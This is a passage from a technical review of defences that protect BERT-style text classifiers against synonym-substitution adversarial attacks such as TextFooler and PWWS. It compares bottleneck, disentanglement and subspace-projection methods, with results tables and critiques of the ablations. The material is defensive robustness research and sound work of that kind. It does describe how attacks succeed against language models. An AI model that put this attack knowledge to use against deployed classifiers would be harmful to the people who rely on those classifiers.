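| | Bottleneck + FreeLB | 94.4% | 70.8% | 64.0% |
| IMDB | BERT | 91.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
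| | Bottleneck | 91.5% | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| | Bottleneck + FreeLB | 92.4% | 64.3% | 52.7% |

Zhang and colleagues also removed the 15% limit on SST-2. Accuracy under TextFooler then dropped to 5.6% for BERT and 21.1% for the bottleneck. Accuracy with FreeLB alone was 8.1%.

The compression penalty and the smaller layer width both contribute to the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the width at 100 and raised β from 0 to 6 on SST-2, accuracy under attack rose and then fell. At β = 0 the bottleneck is an ordinary linear layer of the same width, so the penalty must account for some of the benefit. Small layers also did better than large ones under attack, until they became too small.

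Their evidence that the layer selects robust features is weaker. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct label fell, then added up the shares of the words whose sentiment matched the sentence's label. On attacked SST-2 sentences, these words contributed −7.9% for plain BERT and 4.6% for the bottleneck model. But plain BERT classified only 2.7% of those sentences correctly, compared with 37.1% for the bottleneck model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score rises with accuracy, so the difference may simply reflect how much more often the bottleneck model withstood the attack.

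### InfoBERT: a bottleneck on the word vectors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, had already applied the principle at the other end of the model, to the word vectors that enter BERT's first layer. The mutual information between a whole text and all its word vectors is too hard to compute, so they add up the mutual information between each word Xᵢ and its own vector Tᵢ. For a text of n words, training maximises

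I(Y;T) − nβ · Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ).

They proved that this is a lower bound on the full bottleneck objective when that objective is written as a quantity to maximise.

Wang and colleagues treat each word vector as the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Their estimate of the mutual information grows with the squared distances between the vectors of different words, so minimising it moves these vectors closer together. This could make a substitution less effective, since the classifier would receive nearly the same input before and after the swap.

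InfoBERT's second component is called anchoring. It ranks the words in a text by gradient size, then excludes the highest-ranked words as too easy to attack and the lowest-ranked, such as punctuation, as uninformative. For sentence pairs, it keeps the words between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Training then raises the mutual information between these words and the final vector of the classification marker. One risk is that anchoring excludes a word whose gradient is large because it indicates the label, as "charming" might in a short review.

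Wang and colleagues tested the bottleneck and anchoring, separately and together, on sentence pairs that people had written to fool language models. With neither, the large version of BERT got 26.5% right, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The bottleneck alone raised this to 27.7%, anchoring alone to 28.0%, and both together to 29.2%.

InfoBERT far outscored plain BERT in one test with TextFooler, probably mostly because the texts were created to fool BERT rather than InfoBERT. On these altered SNLI pairs, plain BERT scored 0.0% and InfoBERT 36.7%. Plain BERT's score is presumably zero because the set contained only successful attacks on it. On pairs created against RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but different pre-training, plain BERT scored 44.9% and InfoBERT 45.4%. Zhang and colleagues ran a new attack against InfoBERT itself on SST-2, with no limit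 on changed words, and its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 5.6% for BERT and 21.1% for their own layer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that word vectors are the wrong place for a bottleneck because they contain no context. For example, before the first layer, BERT has not yet combined "not" with "funny". They tried the bottleneck after different layers of BERT, and both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack improved as they moved it higher.

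### The case for a second encoder

Xu and colleagues object that compression discards useful as well as useless information. They rely on *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, which introduced the method for images and contains a proof that, at the optimum, the information T carries about the label strictly decreases as β rises. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the label contained 2.30 nats of information. When an ordinary variational bottleneck passed on exactly that much information about the test images, only 1.99 nats concerned the label. The disentangled version retained 2.17 nats about the label.

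The clean accuracy of text classifiers gives little support to this objection. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the plain bottleneck correctly classified 95.1% of AG News items, 91.5% of SST-2 texts and 93.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 94.5%, 91.2% and 93.5% for DisIB. Both scored 84.2% on MR. If compression does discard important information, the effect appears only when the classifier is attacked.

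DisIB drops the price on information and divides the text between two vectors. R is meant to hold the robust features and N the non-robust ones, and training minimises

−I(Y;R) − I(X;N,Y) + I(N;R).

The first term rewards R for predicting the label. The second rewards N for containing the information needed, besides the label, to reconstruct the text. Since the reconstruction network receives the label separately, storing it in N does not improve the reconstruction. The third term penalises any information that R and N share.

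For example, let a text consist of two independent bits, A for its sentiment and B for its genre, with Y = A.

| R contains | N contains | −I(Y;R) | −I(X;N,Y) | I(N;R) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| A and B | B | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| A | A and B | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| A and B | nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| A | nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The intended split has the lowest total. The last two rows show why N needs the reconstruction task. If N is empty, storing the genre in R adds no penalty. Once N contains the genre, the discriminator can detect the overlap, and training pushes the genre out of R.

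This objective separates information by its relevance to the label, not its robustness. Suppose every positive training review praises the film and uses the word "film", while every negative one criticises it and uses "flick". The robust encoder can predict A from the opinion or from the word. Both solutions reach the minimum of −3, but an attacker can defeat the second with one substitution.

N is also misnamed. In the image experiments, a classifier given only the second part recognised 10.1% of the test digits, no better than guessing among ten. A non-robust feature must predict the label, so a part that carries no information about the label contains none. DisIB could still make attacks harder by removing irrelevant details that affect the classifier's predictions, and its noise may also help.

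### Reconstruction target, discriminator and noise

Each encoder reads the text and outputs a vector, and a sampling step adds Gaussian noise to it. A decoder predicts the label from R. The reconstruction network is trained to recover the input from N and the correct label, with squared error as its loss.

Words are discrete, so this network cannot output a slightly wrong text the way an image network can output a slightly wrong picture. Xu and colleagues instead train it to predict the average of the input's token vectors, which is much easier than predicting the text itself.

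The average depends little on the choice between synonyms. Replacing one word in a 20-word sentence moves the average by one twentieth of the distance between the two word vectors, and replacing one in a 238-word review moves it by less than half a percent of that distance. A simple average also ignores word order. The reconstruction loss therefore trains N to record the general content of a text, but does little to make it record whether the text uses "film" or "flick", the kind of detail a word-substitution attack changes.

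The discriminator works much as it does in DTRL. Xu and colleagues also cluster the features before passing them to the discriminator, to make its estimates steadier, but they do not specify the clustering method. The formulas could mislead anyone implementing DisIB. The text defines the discriminator's output as the probability that a pair is matched, but the training formula treats it as the probability that the pair is shuffled. The signs in the overall loss, read literally, would also train the encoders to help the discriminator, when they should make matched and shuffled pairs harder to tell apart.

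The image method adds noise so that the mutual information between the encoder's input and output changes smoothly with the network's weights. If the encoder always gives the same output for an input, the mutual information stays constant over wide ranges of the weights and then jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. Xu and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to 30 for R and 5 for N after trying several values. Raising or lowering the noise in R reduced both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. They do not state whether they chose these values on separate validation data.

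Noise of this size may protect the classifier even without N. If the robust vectors of two labels form two clouds with a standard deviation of 30 in every direction, their centres must be about 99 units apart for the decoder to misclassify at most 5% of them. Training therefore pushes the labels far apart, and a substitution that moves the vector slightly is less likely to carry it across the boundary. How hard this separation is to achieve depends on the scale of the encoder's output, which the paper does not report.

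Xu and colleagues do not make clear whether DisIB still adds noise when it classifies new texts. They write that only the robust encoder and the decoder remain active after training. Their formulas treat sampling as a separate step after the encoder, which suggests that the noise is switched off. But the supplement of *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* counts the noise as part of the encoder's output, and if Xu and colleagues followed that convention, the noise stays on. They promise to release their code, which could settle the question, but link to none. Zhang and colleagues do not address the question for their layer either. This matters because noise during an attack may only confuse the search, by making the probabilities vary from one query to the next.

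### Results

DisIB is trained only on ordinary labelled texts, with no examples from the attacks used to test it. Xu and colleagues attacked 500 texts from the IMDB test set and 1,000 from each of the others. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Test set | BERT | Bottleneck | DisIB | Bottleneck + FreeLB | DisIB + FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 18.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 87.7% |
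| SST-2 | 5.6% | 24.2% | 29.1% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| MR | 8.7% | 20.6% | 31.4% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| IMDB | 1.2% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 54.5% | 84.6% |

DisIB's clean accuracy stays within 1.3 points of BERT's. TextFooler's success rate against DisIB, calculated from the accuracies, is 17.5% on AG News and 23.4% on IMDB, but still 68.1% on SST-2 and 62.7% on MR.

The plain bottleneck accounts for 88% of DisIB's improvement over BERT on AG News, about 80% on SST-2 and IMDB, and 52% on MR. The remaining gap of 5 to 14 points can't all be credited to the split, because the two methods also differ in how they compress and may differ in how much noise they add. In the ablation by Xu and colleagues, removing the whole second line reduced performance by less than the gap between the two methods. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

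DisIB also did better than DTRL, which Xu and colleagues retrained. DTRL's accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 13.1% on MR to 69.5% on AG News. Under A2T, which ranks words by gradient, DisIB scored 56.8% on MR, compared with 50.5% for the plain bottleneck and 47.9% for DTRL.

Adding FreeLB raised DisIB's accuracy under TextFooler by 10 to 17 points. It raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy by 10 points on MR and 5 on AG News, made no difference on SST-2, and lowered it by 3 points on IMDB. Zhang and colleagues had measured a 12-point gain from the same combination on IMDB, but they limited changed words to 15% and used a smaller sample of 200 reviews, which may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues did not test FreeLB alone, so their results do not show how much of the combined robustness adversarial training could have achieved by itself.

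PWWS, the attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, produced the one exception to DisIB's lead over the plain bottleneck.

| Test set | BERT | Bottleneck | DisIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38.9% | 73.5% | 80.6% |
| SST-2 | 12.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% |
| MR | 16.0% | 25.2% | 43.0% |
| IMDB | 1.8% | 53.2% | 46.8% |

Xu and colleagues do not explain the IMDB result. With 500 reviews per model, a difference of about 6 points is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce, and they made many comparisons. With FreeLB added to both models, DisIB was ahead again, by 62.6% to 50.0%. The reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason to repeat the IMDB experiment before relying on the 71.6% result under TextFooler.

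### Why long texts and topics may be easier to protect

Under TextFooler, DisIB correctly classifies most AG News items and IMDB reviews, but fewer than a third of the short review texts in SST-2 and MR. Other defences show a similar pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PGD, a standard adversarial training method, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.1% to 59.0% on AG News and from 0.8% to 35.7% on IMDB, but only from 25.3% to 27.9% on SST-2. The difference therefore probably depends more on the texts than on disentanglement.

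A long review usually expresses its opinion many times. If a classifier gives equal weight to each sign of sentiment, an attacker has to reverse 21 signs in a review with 41, but only two in a sentence with three. Length does not help a classifier that relies on a few words, which may be why undefended BERT does worst of all on IMDB. A defence that makes the model use more of the evidence can therefore help much more on a long text.

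Topic labels may offer a different advantage, since a football report remains recognisable as sport even after several clumsy substitutions. The sentiment of a short review, however, can depend on one adjective, and a slightly wrong substitute may weaken or reverse it. The attack may then have changed the correct label, in which case a defence should not preserve the original one.

Results on the four test sets do not fully separate these explanations. IMDB and MR share the same task, so the gap between their results (71.6% and 31.4%) suggests that text length matters. AG News items are much shorter than IMDB reviews, yet DisIB protects them slightly better, which suggests that the type of label also matters. A cleaner test would be to cut IMDB reviews to 20 words, retrain the defences and attack them again.

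### Running cost

A deployed DisIB model has one encoder and one decoder, so it should need about as much computation per text as the plain bottleneck. Xu and colleagues timed attacks on 1,000 MR sentences and included RSMI, a defence that combines random smoothing with masked words.

| Attack | DTRL | Bottleneck | DisIB | RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 218 s | 254 s | 351 s | 5,666 s |
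| PWWS | 193 s | 200 s | 186 s | 5,315 s |

These times depend on both the model's speed and the number of queries each attack needed. TextFooler used an average of 169 queries per sentence against DisIB, at roughly 2.1 milliseconds each, and 138 against the plain bottleneck, at roughly 1.8 milliseconds each. Under PWWS, DisIB was slightly faster per query. RSMI took about 42 milliseconds per query under TextFooler.

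Training takes more computation because it involves both encoders, the reconstruction network and the discriminator. Xu and colleagues name the high computing and memory requirements as a limitation, especially for large language models, but give no figures. However, DisIB does not require attacking the training set, which would take days for DTRL on IMDB.

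## Projecting onto a subspace of clean features

DTRL and DisIB each train a second encoder to hold what the classifier should ignore. *Subspace Defense*, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues published in March 2024, does not need one. It is based on the idea that the vectors of unmodified texts differ along only a few directions, while attacks mostly push a vector along other directions. Keeping only the directions along which unmodified texts differ should remove most of an attack's effect.

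### Three sets of singular values

The defence acts on BERT's final vector for the classification marker. Zheng and colleagues collected these vectors for the SST-2 test texts, subtracted their average and stacked them as the rows of a matrix H. Singular value decomposition factors this matrix into

H = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, called principal components, ordered by how much the texts differ along them. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, and the square of each is proportional to the variance along its direction. If the singular values fall quickly, a few directions account for nearly all the differences between texts. The vectors then lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, like points scattered near a flat sheet in a room.

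Zheng and colleagues did the same for the attacked texts and for the perturbations, which are the differences between the clean and attacked vectors. The singular values of the clean vectors and the perturbations fell faster than those of the attacked vectors. They concluded that clean features and perturbations each occupy few dimensions, and that the two overlap very little.

The argument works because an attacked vector is the sum of a clean vector and a perturbation. Suppose clean vectors and perturbations each vary along three directions. If these are the same three, the attacked vectors also vary along only three. If the attacked vectors vary along six, the clean and perturbation subspaces have no direction in common. A wider spread therefore suggests that the subspaces differ, but slowly falling singular values are not enough to determine by how much. The fraction of each perturbation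 that lies inside the clean subspace would measure this directly, but Zheng and colleagues do not report it.

### A two-dimensional example

To project a vector h onto the first p clean directions, put them in a matrix V_p and compute

ĥ = V_p V_pᵀ h.

Suppose vectors have two dimensions and the four clean texts are (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are positive, and (−4, −3) and (−3, −4), which are negative. The singular values are 9.9 and 1.4, and the diagonal direction (1, 1) accounts for 98% of the variance. Projecting a vector onto this direction replaces both of its numbers with their average. Suppose also that the classifier labels a vector (a, b) positive if 2a − b is above zero. It classifies all four texts correctly.

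The table shows three attacks on the text at (4, 3).

| Change made by the attack | Attacked vector | Score | Projected vector | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 |
| (−2, 2) | (2, 5) | −1 | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 |
| (−3, 1) | (1, 4) | −2 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| (−5, −4) | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The change (−2, 2) is at right angles to the clean direction, so the projection removes it completely. The projection also removes enough of (−3, 1) to restore the correct answer. The last change runs almost entirely along the clean direction, so the projection leaves most of it in place and the answer stays wrong.

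The original classifier was vulnerable because it gave weight to a direction in which clean texts hardly differ. After projection, its score is the average of a and b. When the output layer is linear, projecting the features always has the same effect as changing the layer's weights in this way.

Zheng and colleagues tried the projection on SST-2. Accuracy stayed high even with few dimensions, and accuracy under TextFooler improved. Projecting onto the leading directions of the attacked vectors did not improve robustness, so the benefit does not come just from having fewer dimensions. With two clean directions, the projection also removed the unusually large values that the attack had produced in some of the 768 positions. The description does not specify whether TextFooler searched again with the projection in place or they projected texts that had already fooled the original model.

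*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) describes an earlier defence that projects onto a curved surface instead. It trains a generative network to produce vectors like those of natural texts. For each new text, the network generates several candidates, and the classifier receives the one closest to the text's own vector. Because clean vectors form separate clusters, the network also receives a code that selects a cluster. Under the attack limits of Li, Xu and colleagues, the defence raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 27.9% to 50.0% on AG News and from 2.3% to 44.2% on IMDB, with almost no change in clean accuracy. However, the candidates are random, so some of the gain may come from answers that vary between queries.

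### Learning the subspace

The full defence learns its subspace during training. A linear layer reduces the 768 numbers to r numbers, and another linear layer expands them to 768 again:

ĥ = W₂(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The classifier receives only ĥ. With r = 5, the two layers have 8,453 parameters, compared with about 0.9 million in each of DTRL's encoders. A reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², trains the layers to preserve as much of the clean vector as possible. If BERT stayed fixed and this were the only loss, the best solution would be the subspace that singular value decomposition finds.

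But BERT trains at the same time, so it can also reduce the loss by moving clean vectors into the subspace. In the extreme case, the layers would discard nothing from a clean text and would remove only what an attack pushes outside. The reconstruction loss gives BERT no reason to let perturbations fall outside, because its formula uses only clean texts. Attacks enter training through a different term. The complete loss is

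L = L_adv + L_recon + λ·L_HSIC,

where L_adv is the classification loss after a worst-case change to the word vectors. The full method thus includes adversarial training, which makes FreeLB a fairer comparison than plain fine-tuning.

### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

L_HSIC penalises dependence between the part the layers keep, ĥ, and the part they discard, h − ĥ. Zheng and colleagues reason that the learned subspace will inevitably retain some irrelevant features, and that making the two parts independent reduces the perturbation left in ĥ.

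They write that ordinary principal component analysis already makes the kept and discarded parts independent, but in general it makes them only uncorrelated. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that the absence of linear correlation implies independence only for normally distributed data. The criterion therefore adds a condition that principal component analysis does not guarantee.

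For example, suppose the kept part is a single number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the discarded part is its square. Their correlation is zero, yet the kept part completely determines the discarded part. A stricter test must also consider nonlinear relationships. According to the tutorial *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021), two variables are independent if and only if all bounded continuous functions of them are uncorrelated.

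The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks this by comparing similarities. Take two texts and measure how similar their kept parts are and how similar their discarded parts are. If pairs that are alike in one respect also tend to be alike in the other, the parts depend on each other. Write u and v for the kept and discarded parts of one text, and u′ and v′ for those of another. A kernel k gives the similarity of two vectors. The criterion is

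HSIC(u,v) = E[k(u,u′)·k(v,v′)] + E[k(u,u′)]·E[k(v,v′)] − 2·E[a(u)·b(v)],

where E is an average over texts, a(u) is the average similarity of u to the kept parts of all texts, and b(v) is the same for the discarded parts.

In the example with squares, let the similarity be 1 for equal numbers and 0 otherwise. Two kept numbers are equal with probability 1/3, and two squares are equal with probability 5/9. Equal kept numbers always have equal squares, so the first average is 1/3. The criterion is therefore 1/3 + 5/27 − 10/27 = 4/27, or about 0.15. If the two parts were independent, the first average would be 5/27 and the criterion would be zero.

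Zheng and colleagues use a radial basis function kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, HSIC is zero only if the parts are independent. They prefer HSIC to mutual information because estimates of mutual information in high-dimensional spaces are approximate and take a lot of computation. HSIC needs only the similarities within a batch (496 pairs for each part in a batch of 32 texts). It also needs no trained discriminator, which can miss dependence if it is weak, although a small batch can still give a misleading estimate.

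They also cite InfoBERT's weaker results as a sign that mutual information is hard to optimise. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because InfoBERT applies its bottleneck to the word vectors and also differs in other ways.

Anyone implementing the criterion has to choose the kernel's width. If the width is very small, all different texts have similarities near 0, and if it is very large, all similarities are near 1. In both cases the criterion is close to zero, however dependent the parts are. Zheng and colleagues give neither the width nor the weight λ. Their loss formula sums the criterion over individual texts, but the criterion is defined only for a set of texts, so an implementation should compute it once per batch.

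As in the other defences, independence is an awkward target because non-robust features also predict the label. BERT can avoid the penalty for discarding such a feature either by removing it from its vector, which would help, or by storing it in the kept part, which would leave the classifier vulnerable. In practice, the independence term still raised accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 41.3% to 78.6%.

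### Results of Subspace Defense

Zheng and colleagues tested BERT with three attacks. The table shows the results for TextFooler, with success rates calculated from the accuracies.

| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Fine-tuning | 92.1% | 5.3% | 94.2% |
| | FreeLB | 92.0% | 34.7% | 62.3% |
| | Subspace Defense | 92.3% | 78.6% | 14.8% |
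| AG News | Fine-tuning | 94.7% | 14.7% | 84.5% |
| | FreeLB | 95.0% | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| | Subspace Defense | 93.8% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| SST-2 | Fine-tuning | 92.1% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| | FreeLB | 91.7% | 29.4% | 67.9% |
| | Subspace Defense | 91.3% | 46.3% | 49.3% |

The SST-2 result appears as 43.6% elsewhere in the same paper, so one of the two figures probably has its digits swapped. Under BERT-Attack, Subspace Defense scored 78.6% on IMDB, 38.6% on AG News and 36.5% on SST-2, again ahead of every other method. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

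The lead over the best competitor varies. On IMDB, RobustT, an earlier method by Zheng and others, reached 71.0% under TextFooler. It searches for a smaller network inside BERT that is more robust than the whole. Projection protects AG News much less well than IMDB, whereas DisIB protected both to a similar degree. Topic labels are therefore not always easier to defend than sentiment.

Three other datasets contain sentence pairs. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question; in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another; and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing.

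| Test set | Fine-tuning | FreeLB | RobustT | Subspace Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 4.7% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 33.5% |
| MNLI | 7.7% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 21.6% |
| QQP | 24.8% | 27.4% | 47.2% | 34.1% |

On QQP, RobustT is 13 points ahead and InfoBERT, at 34.4%, is slightly ahead. Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this result. Substituting a word can easily change whether two questions match, so attacks on this task may push vectors along the directions that separate the clean texts. The projection would then keep much of the perturbation, as it does for the last attack in the two-dimensional example.

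The best subspace had between 5 and 10 dimensions. Clean accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack stayed high until a threshold and then declined, because a large subspace discards little. Zheng and colleagues also compared their two linear layers with versions that include a non-linear step. On SST-2, the linear version scored 31.1% with 5 dimensions and 28.8% with 10, while the non-linear one scored 27.7% and 18.4%. They suggest that non-linearity lets perturbations back into even a small subspace. These scores are all far below the main result of 46.3%, so the comparison probably left out other parts of the method.

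### PURE: removing the leading direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, do almost the opposite. Their method, PURE, removes the leading direction and keeps the rest. It works on one text at a time, using the vectors of all its tokens from BERT's last layer:

1. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X and find its leading direction v₁ by singular value decomposition.
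2. Subtract the part of each token vector that lies along v₁: X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.
3. Mix the remaining token vectors with a form of attention that has no trained parameters.
4. Average the results into one vector and classify it.

The whole model is fine-tuned as usual with these steps in place, without adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues expect the leading direction to hold mostly common features, such as the effects of frequent words, which attackers can exploit. Removing that direction should spread the vectors more evenly across the others and leave fewer weak spots near the decision boundary.

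PURE outperformed fine-tuning on all eight datasets tested. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler for four of them. The task in SUBJ is to decide whether a sentence is subjective, and in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Test set | Fine-tuning | FreeLB | Best other defence | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 18.1% | 30.4% |
| MR | 5.4% | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.9% |
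| SUBJ | 25.3% | 44.4% | 50.3% | 67.9% |
| MRPC | 2.3% | 11.5% | 22.0% | 17.2% |

On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%, and TextFooler still succeeded on 66.6% of the texts that PURE had classified correctly. FreeLB's 10.8% is far below the 29.4% that Zheng and colleagues measured, so the results of the two defences are not directly comparable. Training took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

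The removal step does little by itself. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with the removal step alone, 16.1% with the attention step alone, and 30.4% with both. PURE also benefits from the randomness of its singular value decomposition, a fast approximation that starts from random numbers. With the exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% on SST-2 and 3.9% on MRPC, where it was barely above fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues speculate that the approximation's unpredictable results make it harder to construct an attack.

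The results are also sensitive to a scaling factor in the attention step. On SST-2, a factor of 1.5 gave 30.4%, but 1.0 gave 23.3% and 2.0 gave 20.5%. The best figure matches the main test result, so Wang and colleagues apparently chose the factor on the test set. The improvement over fine-tuning is too large for that choice to explain all of it, but a replication might find a smaller improvement.

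PURE hardly helped Qwen2.5, a newer language model that predicts text from left to right, raising its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three directions raised it to 13.2%. Removing five raised it only to 13.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. The best number of directions to remove evidently depends on the model.

### Can both methods be right?

Subspace Defense keeps the directions in which different texts differ the most, while PURE removes the direction that dominates the tokens within a single text. These directions may not be the same, so the two methods can agree on what to discard. For example, suppose the first number in every token vector is 5 in every text. PURE removes this direction because it dominates each text. Subspace Defense also ignores it, because it subtracts the average before looking for directions, and the texts do not differ along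 this one.

Subspace Defense and PURE conflict if the first number in every token's vector is 5 in positive reviews and −5 in negative ones. That direction carries the sentiment and dominates both within and across texts, so Subspace Defense would keep it and PURE would delete it.

There is good evidence that the directions in which text vectors vary most carry the label. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight language models and tried to classify texts using a single dimension of each text's vector. Dimensions that varied more between texts predicted the label better. In BERT, the most variable dimension alone gave 77.6% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 91.9% for the full model. On QNLI, the fifth most variable did almost as well as the whole vector. Earlier work that they review traces these dimensions to word frequency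 in the pre-training data. They still vary the most after fine-tuning, so they may carry both word frequency and the label.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the conflict is real for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. They measured a similarity of 0.794 between token vectors of the same text and estimated a similarity of only 0.129 between arbitrary token vectors. Most of what the tokens of a text have in common is therefore specific to that text, and could well include information about the label. They also warn that the leading component may carry essential information in some tasks, such as the key legal concept in a legal document.

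PURE can still work because BERT is fine-tuned with the removal in place, so if the removal deletes the sentiment from one direction, BERT can learn to store it in others. Subspace Defense also retrains BERT, so neither PURE's success nor Subspace Defense's main results show whether the leading direction of an ordinary BERT is harmful or safe. The projection that Zheng and colleagues applied without retraining is better evidence about where perturbations lie in an ordinary model. The methods could be combined, with PURE acting on the token vectors and a projection acting on the vector for the whole text.

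### Disentangled contrastive learning

*Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Learning Robust Textual Representations* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses "disentangled" in a different sense. It separates two training goals but does not split the representation. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to versions of the same text and different vectors to different texts. For the first goal, the method uses a loss that pulls the vector of a text towards that of a copy with WordNet synonyms substituted in. For the second, it uses a normalisation step that keeps the vectors of different texts spread out.

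On texts altered by PWWS, accuracy on SNLI rose from 87.4% with plain BERT to 90.5% with the projection. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the score rose only from 47.0 to 48.2, while adversarial training reached 55.1. The SNLI test was mild, since plain BERT lost less than four points. In Zhao and Mao's experiments, the same attack succeeded on 98.5% of the pairs BERT had classified correctly.

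## Measuring what the separation itself contributes

DTRL, DisIB and Subspace Defense each penalise dependence between the part of a representation that the classifier uses and the part it ignores. All three papers include an ablation, which removes one component of a method and retrains the rest, and can show how much this penalty adds to robustness. Xu and colleagues do not name the test set for their ablation, but it is almost certainly SST-2, because the full model's accuracy under each of four attacks is within 0.4 points of their main SST-2 result.

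The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. The undefended models differ between papers, so only comparisons within one method are meaningful.

| Method | Version | Penalty on dependence | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTRL | Full | Yes | 17.8% | – | – |
| | Augmentation only | No | 8.3% | – | – |
| | Plain BERT | No | 4.4% | – | – |
| DisIB | Full | Yes | 29.3% | – | – |
| | No reconstruction | Yes | 23.5% | – | – |
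| | No discriminator | No | 24.7% | – | – |
| | No second encoder | No | 27.4% | – | – |
| | Plain BERT | No | 5.6% | – | – |
| Subspace Defense | Full | Yes | 43.6% | 49.3% | 78.6% |
| | No adversarial training | Yes | 36.4% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| | No independence term | No | 26.5% | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| | No projection | No | 29.4% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| | Plain BERT | No | 6.1% | 14.7% | 5.3% |

### DTRL: the missing run

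DTRL scores 13.4 points higher than plain BERT, and augmentation alone accounts for 3.9 of those points. Zhao and Mao's ablation only reuses results from their main comparison. None of the models in it keeps the natural-or-adversarial classifier and drops only the discriminator, so the ablation cannot show how much of the other 9.5 points comes from the independence penalty.

With 872 test texts, the choice of texts could explain a difference of about 3 points between two models. The 9.5-point gap is larger, but part of it could come from noise added to DTRL's vectors. Zhao and Mao write that they train both encoders with the reparameterisation trick, a technique for training networks that draw random samples. This suggests that DTRL adds such noise, although the pseudocode doesn't show this step.

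The ablation also includes the baseline from *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, which scored 8.7%. Zhao and Mao label this baseline as lacking a discriminator, but the published method has one. If their version kept the discriminator, a split trained without adversarial texts added only 4.3 points to plain BERT.

### DisIB: most of the gain survives without a split

DisIB gains 23.7 points over plain BERT. Without the second encoder, the reconstruction network and the discriminator, the gain is still 21.8 points, or 92% of the total. This stripped version has only an encoder, a sampling step that adds noise, and a decoder, so it does no separation. It also does better than the plain bottleneck, which scored 24.2% on SST-2 in the main results. The noise is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the stripped version's gain.

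Removing the whole second line does less harm than removing only one piece of it, which is odd if each piece contributes. Chance is a likely explanation. The pseudocode lists the two encoders separately. If they share no weights, the second encoder can influence the classifier only through the discriminator, so removing either one should produce equally robust classifiers. Yet the scores of those two versions differ by 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 points that Xu and colleagues lost by removing the whole second line.

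The version without reconstruction should behave similarly, because an empty second vector satisfies the discriminator. Treating all three reduced versions as repeated runs of one model gives an average of 25.2%, 4.1 points below the full method. The full model also beats all three under each of the other attacks. But these results all come from one trained copy of the full model, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. If the split had no effect, that copy would still have a one in four chance of being the best of the four.

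The ablation also contains errors. It gives DeepWordBug's success rate against the full model as 15.9%. Together with an accuracy under attack of 40.0%, this would imply a clean accuracy of 47.6%. The figures for the other three attacks imply about 89%, so the success rate should be about 55%, close to the 54.5% in the main results. In the prose, Xu and colleagues put the average loss over the four attacks at 3.6 points without the discriminator and 2.0 without the second line, but their figures give 4.5 and 2.5.

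The same arithmetic suggests that the second line lowers clean accuracy, from about 91% without it to 89% for the full model. The main results list 91.2% for the full model on SST-2, but the success rates printed beside that figure also imply 89%.

### Subspace Defense: the largest effect

The strongest evidence that separation improves robustness comes from *Subspace Defense*. Removing the independence term, the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, lowers accuracy under TextFooler by 37.3 points on IMDB, 12.0 on AG News and 17.1 on SST-2. The full method's SST-2 accuracy under attack is 43.6% in the ablation but 46.3% in the main results, and using the higher figure would make the drop 19.8 points. Removing the term changes clean accuracy by at most one point.

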